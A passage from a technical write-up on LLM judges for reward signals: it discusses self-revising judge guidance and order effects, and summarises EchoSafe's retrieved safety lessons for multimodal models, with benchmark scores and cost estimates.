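This design needs no labelled pool, encoder or index. But the judge's standard changes as it works, as with a growing example pool, and the order of the cases can affect the result. In three random orders of VL-RewardBench, the version that revised its guidance on all pairs scored between 61.0% and 67.7%, while the selective version varied by about 1 point. For a reward signal, a developer could let the judge build its guidance on a trial set, have a person check it and then freeze it. In the study, the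 judge summarised the guidance whenever it passed 10,000 characters, so a reviewer could read it in about ten minutes. Without human labels, however, the judge cannot learn which hints a particular team considers acceptable.

### Retrieved lessons

*Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests EchoSafe, a system that helps a model decide whether to answer a question about an image. After each response, the model writes a safety lesson of up to 50 words and stores it with an embedding of the question and image. For a new question, EchoSafe retrieves the three lessons with the most similar embeddings.

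The test questions come in pairs, much like boundary pairs. For example, one question asks for tips on evading taxes and the other asks for legal ways to pay less tax. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful questions the model refuses and the share of harmless questions it answers. It therefore measures the model's responses, not the accuracy of a judge's labels. The results below are for Qwen 2.5-VL 7B.

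| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing from memory | 34.0 |
| Similar past questions with the model's responses | 76.9 |
| Random lessons | 80.8 |
| Similar lessons | 87.9 |

The first score is an average across the six question categories. Similar lessons beat random ones by 7.1 points, but random lessons alone achieved 87% of the total gain. The memory started empty for each category, so even the random lessons used for a fraud question came from other fraud questions. The random condition was therefore rather like a set of examples for one type of case, which suggests that a short fixed list of lessons for each type might achieve much of the gain.

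Lessons beat raw questions and responses by 11 points. But the raw responses were the model's own and could be unsafe, whereas people assigned the labels in a judge's pool, so the comparison doesn't show that lessons would beat correctly labelled cases.

A model could turn each labelled case into a lesson for the judge. The pregnancy case might become "A hint that lets the listener guess the secret counts as a breach." Three such lessons take about 200 tokens, so a million labels on Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $3,400, compared with $9,000 for full retrieved examples. EchoSafe itself took 1.33 times as long as the model alone and used 1.69 times as much computation, partly to write new lessons.

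Retrieving lessons instead of full cases removes most of the added tokens and some of the reading. At a minute each, a reviewer could check 2,000 lessons in 33 hours, compared with 167 hours for the full cases. The method still needs an encoder and an index, and the neighbours still change, so two responses can receive different lessons and different scores. A lesson can also misstate a correct case. If the model summarised the pregnancy case as "Never discuss a friend's absences", the judge could penalise the response that declines to give a reason.
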